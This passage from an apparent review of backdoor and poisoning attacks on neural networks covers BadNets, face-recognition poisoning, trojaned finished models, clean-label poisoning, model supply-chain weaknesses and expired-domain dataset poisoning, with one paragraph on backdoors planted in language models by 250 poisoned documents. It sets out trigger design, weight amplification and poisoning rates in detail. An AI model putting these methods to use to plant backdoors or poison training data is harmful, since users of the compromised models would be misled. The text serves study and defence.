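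Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in the sign networks. They suggest this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear in the data at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers. When they compared the last convolutional layer's average outputs for clean and triggered images, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. A defender might find and remove such neurons, which is the idea behind the pruning defences, but Gu and colleagues first used them to strengthen the attack.

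### Survival through transfer learning

In the third scenario, the attacker publishes the American network online. A user downloads it, keeps the convolutional layers and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The Swedish signs have five classes instead of three, and the attacker's original target is not among them, so the attack succeeds if the retrained network has high accuracy on clean signs and low accuracy on triggered ones.

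Gu and colleagues also retrained an honest American network in the same way. It classified 72.7% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 70.2% of signs with the sticker. The network derived from the backdoored one scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, but was much weaker. The sticker had caused nearly every American sign to be misclassified, but it lowered accuracy on Swedish signs by only 13.3 points. The gap between the two networks on signs with the sticker was 8.6 points. The effect also varied by class. Accuracy on warning signs with the sticker was only 40.9%, but the honest network's accuracy on them was also low, at 50.8%.

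The neurons that had detected the sticker on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones, as expected, because the user had not changed the layers containing them. The weakening probably comes from the new layers on top. A neuron that outputs zero for every training image has no influence on the loss, so the gradient for its outgoing weights is zero, and retraining leaves those weights near their random starting values. When a sticker later activates the neuron, it shifts the class scores in an arbitrary direction, which often does not change the label.

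A larger disturbance should change more labels. Before publishing the network, the attacker can therefore multiply the weights and biases that feed the trigger neurons by a factor $k$. The function $\phi$ in this layer replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so for any positive $k$

$$\phi(k w a + k b) = k\,\phi(w a + b)$$

and each trigger neuron's output grows by exactly that factor. Gu and colleagues call this backdoor strengthening. They retrained a Swedish network for each value of $k$:

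| $k$ | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Clean accuracy compared with honest network (72.7%) | Triggered accuracy compared with honest network (70.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | +2.2 points | −8.6 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | −1.4 points | −20.5 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | −4.4 points | −25.1 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | −7.4 points | −29.7 points |
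| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | −10.3 points | −35.9 points |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | −11.9 points | −37.4 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | −13.3 points | −39.4 points |

The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average 25% drop in accuracy after retraining but doesn't mention amplification. That figure comes from the amplified network with $k = 20$, whose accuracy on triggered signs was 25.1 points below the honest network's. An attacker who publishes a backdoored network without amplifying it causes about a third of that drop.

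Amplification also reduces clean accuracy more than Gu and colleagues say. They put the loss at $k = 20$ at 3%, but by their own figures it is 4.4 points compared with the honest network and 6.6 points compared with the backdoored network before amplification. If the trigger neurons were inactive on clean images, multiplying their output would not affect clean accuracy. The steady loss suggests that they respond weakly to some clean signs, and that amplification turns these responses into errors.

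For an attacker, $k = 10$ may be the better choice, since it is only 1.4 points less accurate than the honest network and produces a drop of 20.5 points. A user with no honest network for comparison might accept either one. The publisher also needs the model to stay accurate on American signs, because anyone can test a downloaded model on the public validation set for its original task. The 2019 journal version lists high accuracy on the original task among the attacker's goals, but gives no figures for the amplified networks on American signs.

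### What the experiments can support

*BadNets* shows convincingly that a network can learn a secret rule without extra parts, and that an accuracy check on clean images can miss it. It is weaker evidence of how large the effects would be elsewhere, because MNIST is an easy task with a trigger in a fixed position, and the American sign task has only three classes. Gu and colleagues also report one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs. This matters most for the Swedish networks, where the backdoored version was 13.7 points more accurate than the honestly trained one on clean mandatory signs. There is no obvious reason for a backdoor to improve accuracy on those signs, so differences of a few points between two networks may be chance.

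The attacker in *BadNets* is very powerful, but the attacks on digits and American signs used little of that power. Gu and colleagues added mislabelled images and sometimes adjusted the training settings. They edited weights directly only to strengthen the backdoor before transfer. Much of the attack is therefore open to people with less control than a dishonest training service, provided they can get enough images into the training set.

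### The model supply chain

The transfer attack works only if somebody downloads the attacker's network. To see how hard that would be to arrange, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which in 2017 was a popular source of pre-trained networks and hosted 39 models. A public wiki linked to a page for each model, and that page gave the address of the weights, usually on another server. The page was also supposed to give a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. An attacker could edit the wiki, break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted.

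Checking the hash would catch a swapped file, but users did not seem to be doing so. The page for one well-known model, Network in Network, listed a hash that did not match the file. By the time of the journal version, the page had 63 stars and 25 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The model's author had most likely updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Gu and colleagues examined 27 model pages for that version and found that 20 listed no hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people probably downloaded the files by hand. Keras, another popular software library, had a bug that skipped the check. When Gu and colleagues replaced a model's hash with zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug and recommended that repositories adopt digital signatures, as distributors of ordinary software already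 had.

Model sharing has since grown. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced an agreement to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, reports that Hugging Face, now the main repository, hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users. Signatures arrived more slowly, with an open-source security group releasing a general tool for signing models of any format and size in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA uses the resulting standard to sign each version of the models in its catalogue. The signature covers a list of hashes for all the files, so a user can verify the weights and the configuration together.

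This closes the gap that Gu and colleagues found in the Caffe Zoo, where a stranger could replace a clean model. It does not stop a dishonest publisher, who can sign a backdoored network as easily as a clean one. Meiklejohn (2025), in *Position*, proposes that publishers also prove properties of the datasets they trained on. That would help against a backdoor planted by poisoning, but only if the proof covers all the training data. It would not stop an attacker who edits the weights by hand, because that requires no poisoned data.

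Many developers do not appear to check where their models come from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code on GitHub, and 419 more models that people had made by retraining flagged ones. They saw no sign of such checks in the recurring patterns of code that loaded these models. However, a flag does not prove an attack. The flagged model that appeared most often, for example, was one that Hugging Face itself provides for software tests.

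Some of the flags concern backdoors in the architecture, where a hidden part of the network changes the output when a trigger appears. This resembles the extra branch that *BadNets* ruled out by fixing the architecture. But someone who downloads a complete model from a repository usually accepts the publisher's architecture too, so the attacker may no longer have to hide the trigger detector in the weights.

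Most of the attacks that people have found on Hugging Face are cruder than BadNets. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the end of the model files hid a program for taking over Windows computers. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes reporting four cases of real malware to Hugging Face, which removed one of the models within two days. A BadNet's file contains no hostile code, only the same kind of numbers as any other network's, so a malware scanner has nothing to detect. A low count of infected files is therefore weak evidence of how many backdoored networks are in circulation.

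The user can then only examine the network itself. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. It focused on inspecting models after training because organisations often cannot see how a supplier trained them. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call standard AI supply chains a major vulnerability and judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

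## The Chen et al. attack with a few dozen training images

Gu and colleagues never tried poisoning less than 10% of the training images. Later in 2017, Chen and colleagues backdoored a face recognition system with a few dozen training photographs. Companies were already using such systems to open doors and check boarding passes, so an attacker could gain a lot by passing for someone else.

Chen and colleagues' attacker is an insider who can add labelled photographs to the training set but knows neither the network nor the rest of the set. To simulate this, they used one part of their data to train the network, a second to supply faces for the poisoned images, and a third to test the result.

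### One photograph or a pattern as the trigger

In the simpler version of the attack, the trigger is a single photograph $k$, perhaps of the attacker, which the network should label with the target's name. A camera or a file conversion may alter the pixels a little, so the attack also has to cover near copies of $k$:

$$\Sigma(k) = \left\{\mathrm{clip}(k + \delta) : \delta \in [-5, 5]^{H \times W \times 3}\right\}$$

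Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the photograph, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Each value may change by up to 5, and "clip" cuts off anything outside that range. The attacker draws a few of these copies, labels them with the target's name and adds them to the training set, so the network needs to memorise little more than one picture.

A pattern gives the attacker more, because it should work on any face. To add a pattern $k$ to a photograph $x$, Chen and colleagues blend the two:

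$$\Pi_\alpha(k, x) = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha) x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. If a pixel is 100 in the face and 200 in the pattern, a ratio of 0.2 gives 120 and 0.02 gives 102. Chen and colleagues used two patterns, a picture of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty and an image of random coloured noise. The noise is much harder to see at the same ratio.

Nobody can blend cartoon cats into their own face in front of a camera, so another variant uses a picture of glasses. It replaces the pixels that the glasses cover and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. The blended-accessory variant makes the glasses partly transparent:

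$$\Pi_\alpha(k, x)_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha k_{i,j} + (1-\alpha) x_{i,j} & \text{where the glasses cover pixel } (i,j) \\ x_{i,j} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for the training images, which someone might inspect, and to 1 at test time, when the attacker wears the glasses.

The results for the random pattern suggest why a network trained on a faint pair of glasses also responds to a solid one. With 577 poisoned images, a network trained at a ratio of 0.1 gave the target label to 27.96% of test images that carried the pattern at 0.1, while a network trained at 0.2 did so for only 6.80% of them. At a test ratio of 0.5, both networks gave the target label to more than 99.8% of the images. Training on a fainter pattern therefore seems to make the network more sensitive to it, and a much stronger pattern easily triggers the target label.

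### Results on 1,283 faces

The photographs came from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, a collection of video frames of named people. After Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, 1,283 people and about 600,000 images remained. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network, which had an accuracy of 97.83% on clean images when trained without poisoning. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 85%, since a security system would reject an uncertain match.

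The share in the fourth column below assumes a target with the average number of photographs.

| Trigger | Blend ratio in training / at test | Poisoned images | Share of the images with the target's name | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | none | 5 | 1% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 0.2 / 0.5 | 115 | 20% | 97.43% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 / 0.2 | 115 | 20% | 83.00% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 / 0.2 | 577 | 55% | 99.89% |
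| Medium glasses, either style | 1 / 1 | 57 | 11% | about 90% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 0.2 / 1 | 57 | 11% | above 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses | 0.2 / 1 | 57 | 11% | 7.25% |
| Medium black-framed glasses | 0.2 / 1 | 115 | 20% | 22.13% |
| Every pair of glasses tested | 0.2 / 1 | 577 | 55% | above 90% |

The attack succeeded in all ten trials using five copies of one photograph. The test images were that photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it. The tests included no other photograph of the same person, so the result does not show that an attacker could fool the system by standing in front of a camera.

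Among the blended glasses, the black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned training images as the purple sunglasses. Chen and colleagues think this is because sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes, which gives the network more changed pixels to learn from. An attacker who doesn't know the model cannot test triggers in advance and might easily choose one that fails.

Accuracy on clean images barely changed. It stayed between 97.5% and 98% with glasses as the trigger, and was lowest, at 95.59%, when the attack used 1,154 images with a very faint Hello Kitty. Chen and colleagues tried other patterns and other glasses on the backdoored networks, and none produced the target label.

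### Few images overall, many for one person

The 57 poisoned images are about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but all of them are labeled with the target's name. The average person in the dataset has about 468 images, so the poisoned images make up roughly 11% of those with that label. At 577 poisoned images, the number at which every pair of glasses worked, they outnumber the target's real images.

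This matters because Chen and colleagues balanced their training data, drawing 90 images per person in each epoch (round of training). For an average target, about ten of the 90 would be poisoned. Over 450 epochs, training would use poisoned images about 4,400 times, or each one about 77 times. If the target had 5,000 real photographs, adding the same 57 poisoned images would make only about one of the 90 poisoned. Chen and colleagues chose their targets at random and did not vary the number of real photographs, so their results do not show whether 57 images would be enough against such a person.

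The blending hides the glasses, but the poisoned images still show other people's faces under the target's name. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random images from the whole dataset has about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 57 poisoned ones. Checking 20 images from the target's folder raises that chance to about 90%. The reviewer does not know who the target is, but can check 20 images for each of the 1,283 people, which is about 26,000 images, or 4% of the dataset. Using so few poisoned images therefore reduces the attacker's effort and makes the attack hard to find through random checks of the whole dataset, but it gives much less protection against a reviewer who compares the faces in each person's folder.

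### Three defences that failed

Chen and colleagues tried to detect the attack by counting the images per label, since the poisoned images should give the target label an unusually high count. But the counts in their dataset were already very uneven, so 57 extra images would not stand out. Even 577 extra images for one person might look like frames from a longer video.

They also computed the average of all training images and removed the 5% furthest from it in $\ell_2$ norm. This removed around 30,000 images but none of the poisoned ones, for either the single photograph or the blended glasses. The filter probably missed them because distance from the average face depends mostly on things like lighting, pose and background. The single photograph is an ordinary face, and faint glasses change only a small part of one. Later filters compare images by the network's activations instead of their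 pixels.

The third defence assumed that the defender had a feature extractor trained on clean data. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a 38-layer network already trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities, and retrained only the last layer on the poisoned set. This reverses the transfer scenario in BadNets, where the early layers were poisoned and the new images were clean.

Five copies of one photograph still gave a 100% success rate. Medium purple sunglasses became harder to use as a trigger. The solid version needed 230 images to reach 93.13%, and the blended version needed 1,154 to reach 95.12%. But the random pattern became easier to use, and 11 images gave 99.86%. A clean extractor has learned no backdoor, but its outputs differ between a face with the pattern and one without. If that difference is large, the last layer needs only a few examples to connect it with a name. Clean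 early layers therefore make some triggers harder to use and others easier, and the defender does not know which kind the attacker has chosen.

### Real glasses, tape and tattoos

To test the attack with real objects, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. They tested one person at a time. For each test, they added the other four people's 20 photographs with the same glasses to the training set under the target's name, along with up to 180 digitally edited images.

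With the sunglasses, two people reached a 100% success rate after 40 poisoned images in total, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 images, every person reached at least 20% with them, which is one of the five test photographs taken of each person. Chen and colleagues argue that one good angle is enough for an attacker, which is true if the system allows several attempts. They also found that edited images alone were not enough, so the attacker had to include real photographs. The glasses are fully visible in those 20 pictures, so the physical attack is less concealed than one that uses only blended images.

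Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday triggers: coloured dots, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, the earrings had a success rate of 69% on a network based on VGG16, and every other trigger had a rate of at least 98%. Untampered networks scored 10%, presumably because about one in ten of the test photographs showed the target.

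The earrings worked poorly as a trigger because they were not on the face itself. Saliency maps indicated that even a backdoored network relied on the middle of the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the success rate for that trigger fell from 99% to 81%.

These results are good evidence that a network can learn a physical trigger, but weak evidence that a few images are enough. The training set had about 430 clean photographs, or 43 per person. A poisoning rate of 25% adds over 140 images labelled with the target's name, more than three times the number of clean photographs of the target. In a harder test, Wenger and colleagues mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and chose the target from the public figures. The sunglasses still worked every time, but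 the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they found that digitally added sunglasses and bandanas could replace real ones in training. They used poisoning rates of up to 40%, which may explain the difference.

Later work has cast doubt on how selective such triggers are. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) used the same face dataset and type of network as Chen and colleagues, and planted backdoors with 50 different accessories. They then searched for working triggers among accessories similar but not identical to the attacker's. In 92% of cases, the best one they found made the network identify more than 80% of faces as the target. Often it differed from the attacker's accessory in kind or colour. This conflicts with the finding that wrong glasses never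 worked, although Chen and colleagues tried only a few patterns and did not search for ones that would succeed. Some of these accidental triggers may be unrelated to the backdoor, since half of the untampered networks also responded this way to some accessory.

If a trigger is unselective, an innocent person in similar sunglasses might set it off and expose the backdoor. An attacker can make such accidents rarer by using a relation between objects as the trigger. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in an object detector that responds to a person holding an umbrella overhead. Its success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off once about 0.9% of the training data was poisoned.

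### Fewer images or a weaker trigger

An attacker can compensate for a small number of poisoned images with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the exchange rate in a simplified model with two classes. Let $\pi$ be the share of one class that the attacker poisons and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, which is the same in training and at test time. For a fixed success rate and small $\pi$, the strength needed is

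$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ with fixed features,} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ with learned features.}$$

When the features are fixed, training adjusts only the weights on them. Poisoning shifts these weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. Adding the trigger to a test image moves it a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, so the push towards the wrong label is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. With a hundredth as many poisoned images, the trigger must therefore be ten times stronger for the same push. A network that learns its own features can learn to detect the trigger, and the push becomes proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. The trigger then needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger for the same reduction in poisoned images.

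The proof covers a single neuron and assumes its feature lines up with the trigger. In experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was also enough for networks that learned features, at every poisoning rate. The theory also fits some of the results on faces. The attack with blended sunglasses needed far more images against VGG-Face, where only the last layer was trained, than against DeepID, which learned all its features from the poisoned data. The random pattern is an exception, perhaps because the fixed features of VGG-Face already responded strongly to it.

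At the extreme, one poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear models and for some simple networks. Their attacker does not see the training examples, but does know how many there are, how large they can be and how the training works. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example must have a length $r$ of at least

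$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is the greatest length of a clean example, $\tau$ is an upper limit on how closely any clean example aligns with the poison's direction, and $C$ is the weight that training gives to errors. The required length grows with $n$, but pixel values in real photographs cannot exceed 255, which limits how long a poisoned example can be. If the clean data have no component in the trigger's direction, $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, regardless of the dataset's size. The corner that was dark in every MNIST image provides such a direction. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a data filter would detect the poisoned example.

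For language models, there is clearer evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that produces gibberish, although the largest model saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern when retraining an existing language model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. If the same holds for face recognition, the balanced sampling that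 Chen and colleagues used would make the attack harder when the target has many real photographs, because the network would see each poisoned image less often.

### Getting images into a web-scale dataset

An insider is still the most obvious person to carry out such an attack. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) consider fixed patterns more realistic than triggers computed for each image, especially for insiders who can edit the training data. But an outsider may also be able to carry out the attack.

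Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a name, and users must download the pictures themselves. Some of the websites have since closed, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and serve different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the about 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M, or around 40,000 pictures.

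Three of the datasets they examined contain faces, each listed with a person's name. Someone who spent $1,000 on expired domains could control at least 0.17% of VGG Face, 0.61% of FaceScrub and 0.32% of PubFig. The VGG Face share is about 4,400 photographs, and Chen and colleagues treated an extractor trained on that dataset as clean. The buyer cannot change the names, but can replace a celebrity's photograph with one of a stranger in sunglasses, which has the same effect as a false label. However, the attack needs a few dozen pictures listed under one celebrity's name, and the pictures on expired domains may be spread over many people.

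Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests without serving any pictures. People were still downloading VGG Face at least three times a month and PubFig at least 15 times. To test the effect of poisoned pictures, they trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set. In 60% of attempts, the model gave one chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. This shows that replaced images can influence a model of this size, but not how many a backdoor would need, because the attack targeted single pictures and used no trigger. They also searched for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously.

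The remedy, which model repositories neglected, is to publish a hash of each picture and discard any download that does not match it. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts did not check them. The maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Checking hashes also discards harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images listed in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

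## Attacks without training data, with correct labels or with faint triggers

BadNets and the face recognition attack of Chen and colleagues both relied on falsely labelled images, which had to be added to the training set before training and which a careful reviewer could catch. Later attacks have drawbacks of their own, but they work on a model whose training data the attacker has never seen, keep every label correct, or use triggers that people tend to overlook.

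### A trojan in a finished model

People often publish a trained network but keep the training data private. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) consider an attacker who downloads such a network, alters it and republishes it. The attacker can read and change every weight but has none of the original training or test images.

They first tried retraining VGG-Face, which Chen and colleagues had treated as a clean feature extractor, on public pictures stamped with a trigger. The retrained network was 99% accurate on stamped public faces, but gave the target's name to only 36% of stamped faces from its original training data. Retraining of this kind changes the weights too little to override what the network has learned about the faces it was originally trained on.

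Their own attack begins by deriving the trigger from the network. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a square or the outline of a logo, and then a neuron in one of the middle layers. Liu and colleagues pick the neuron with the largest total of absolute incoming weights, because changes to the picture move its output most easily. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels inside the shape until the neuron's output is high:

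$$\min_x \sum_j \left(v_j - f_{n_j}(x)\right)^2 \quad \text{changing only the pixels inside the shape}$$

Here $f_{n_j}(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron $n_j$ and $v_j$ is the value the attacker wants. In one case the trigger raised a neuron's output from 0 to 107.

The attacker also needs a substitute for the missing training images. For each person the network can identify, the attacker starts from an average of many public faces and adjusts the pixels until the network returns that person's name with a probability close to 1. These pictures rarely look like the person, but they serve much the same purpose in training. The attacker then retrains the layers above the chosen neuron on two copies of each reconstructed face, one labeled with its own name and the other with the trigger added and labeled with the target's name. This strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target's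 name and weakens other paths to that name, so that faces without the trigger keep their correct names.

With a logo-shaped trigger covering 7% of the picture, accuracy on the original data fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. The trigger produced the target's name on 95.5% of faces from the original data and on every face from an outside collection. The outside faces are an easier test because the network has no correct name for these people. In one example, the untampered network gave its top prediction a probability of only 33%.

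The choice of neuron made a large difference. In one comparison, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of the original faces with the selected neuron and on 47.4% with a random one, which also reduced clean accuracy to 57.3%. An arbitrary logo worked poorly as a trigger because it affects many neurons slightly and none strongly. The attacker can therefore choose the trigger's position and outline, but its colours depend on the network, which makes it more like an adversarial patch than the Post-it note in BadNets. The trigger also has to be fairly conspicuous. A solid square succeeded on 98.8% of the original faces, a square with 30% transparency on 86.8%, and one with 70% transparency on 36.2%.

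Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop and say that the attack takes less than a day. Their timings support this for four smaller models, which recognised speech, estimated age, judged the tone of sentences and steered a simulated car. For VGG-Face, however, reconstructing the training images alone took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, because the search has to run once for every person the model recognises. That is still little computation for an attacker. In the driving simulator, a roadside billboard with the trigger made the car turn right and leave the track.

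The trojan also survived some retraining. When Liu and colleagues turned a trojaned age classifier into a gender classifier by retraining its last two layers, it scored 76.2% on clean faces and 56.0% on triggered ones. A model without the trojan, retrained the same way, scored 76.7% and 74.8%. As with the Swedish traffic signs, the trigger still caused errors but no longer produced a label the attacker had chosen.

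Unlike a malicious trainer, this attacker alters a model whose clean original still exists, so users can avoid the altered copy by getting the model from its first publisher and checking the hash or signature.

### How "trojan" and "backdoor" came to mean the same thing

The words "trojan" and "backdoor" entered the field separately. Liu and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Geigel, *Neural network trojan*, which describes a network trained to output hidden computer commands, such as one that deletes files. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) used the word for malicious functions that a vendor hides in a network it sells. Also in 2017, Liu, Ma and colleagues released an early version of the VGG-Face attack as a Purdue University technical report, while Gu and colleagues were writing about "backdoors".

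"Trojan" suggests a product with something harmful inside, and "backdoor" suggests a secret way in, but both words described the same behaviour, so the distinction had little practical use. By 2019, *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* used "trojaning attack" and "backdoor injection attack" as two names for the same attack, whether the attacker altered the weights or poisoned the data. The TrojAI programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, defines AI trojans as hidden backdoors.

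### Clean-label poisoning of a single picture

Clean-label poisoning does not have to involve a trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted a network to misclassify one particular picture $t$, which the attacker would never touch. They took an ordinary picture $b$ from the class whose label they wanted $t$ to receive. They then searched for a poisoned picture $p$ that looks like $b$ to a person but resembles $t$ to the network:

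$$p = \arg\min_x \|a(x) - a(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\|x - b\|_2^2$$

The function $a$ gives the activations just before the final layer, often called the picture's features, and $\beta$ sets how closely $p$ must resemble $b$. A human labeller correctly gives $p$ the same label as $b$. Training moves the boundary between the classes to fit that label, and $t$ may end up on $b$'s side along with $p$ and be misclassified.

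Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a large pre-trained network, to tell dogs from fish. They attacked each of 1,099 test pictures separately, and one poisoned image was enough every time. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The setting favoured the attack because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit any set of labels.

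A single poisoned image failed when all the layers could change, because the early layers adapted until $p$ and $t$ no longer had similar features. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of $t$ blended in, and made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. The victim was still only retraining an existing network for ten epochs. *MetaPoison* (2020) later demonstrated clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch.

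The attack is useful when the attacker cannot alter the input at test time, for example at a security desk where staff don't allow unusual glasses. But it changes the label of only one picture, whereas a backdoor works on any picture that contains the trigger.

### Making the trigger easier to learn than the picture

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, began by showing that false labels make poisoned images easy to find. They hid 100 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, and sorted the whole training set by that classifier's loss. Anyone inspecting the 300 images with the highest loss would find about 20 of the poisoned ones, all plainly mislabelled.

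The simplest remedy, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. If the target is "bird", the network can classify a stamped bird by its wings and beak, so the loss on that image is low whether or not the network detects the trigger, and training does little to connect the trigger to the label. When Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible targets.

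They therefore made the birds harder to recognise. One method used a generative adversarial network, a program that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. They found the list that best reproduced a bird and the list that best reproduced an image from another class, then generated a picture from a list partway between them. The other method ran PGD against a separate, adversarially trained network, so that the bird's features pointed towards a wrong class. After either change, they added the trigger and kept the label "bird".

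They limited the PGD changes to an $\ell_2$ norm of 300, with pixel values from 0 to 255. This allows a typical change of about 5 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. All the altered images they inspected still matched their labels. With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the PGD version had a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes.

Two further results support their explanation. Throughout training, the network's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and high without it, so the network was classifying these images by the trigger. Turner and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise instead of adversarial changes helped the attack, but adding a lot ruined it. When an image has no recognisable content, the network can classify it using even a weak link between trigger and label, but a weak link later fails on a clear image,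 such as one of a truck. PGD leaves strong evidence for a wrong class in the image, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override it. This may also be why PGD worked better than the generative method, which produced blurry images.

The first version still had a visible black-and-white pattern in one corner. Turner and colleagues replaced it with a faint one that changes pixel values by 16, and repeated it in all four corners because training programs often crop and flip images at random. This version needed about 300 poisoned images. At test time the attacker can use the pattern at full strength, much as Chen and colleagues did with their glasses. Whenever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one almost always worked.

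An attacker who keeps the labels correct therefore needs more images and more preparation. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the BadNets attack with false labels, 75 images were enough. The clean-label attacker also needs a network trained on similar data, although a network with a different design and training set still produced a working, if weaker, attack. In a separate test of the generative method, *HaS-Nets* (2020) reports success rates of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on pictures of clothing, but only with a quarter of the target class poisoned.

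### Narcissus and the contributor who knows one class

Someone who contributes photographs of themselves to a face recognition dataset may not know who else is in it, which makes it hard to train a network to separate all the classes, as Turner's attack requires. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs only some images of the target class and public images of roughly the right kind.

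The attacker trains a surrogate network on the public images, adjusts it briefly on the target class, and looks for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate more confident about images that already belong to the target $y_t$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \sum_{x \text{ in class } y_t} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta), y_t\right)$$

Turner and colleagues made the bird in each poisoned image harder for a network to recognize and used an arbitrary trigger. Zeng and colleagues left the bird unchanged and computed a trigger that resembles the features a network uses to recognize birds. Because the network already learns to detect such features during training, the attack needs very few poisoned images.

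They compared success rates with equal numbers of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, on PubFig (faces of 83 celebrities) and on Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object):

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 images | PubFig, 3 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | false | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blended pattern | false | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |
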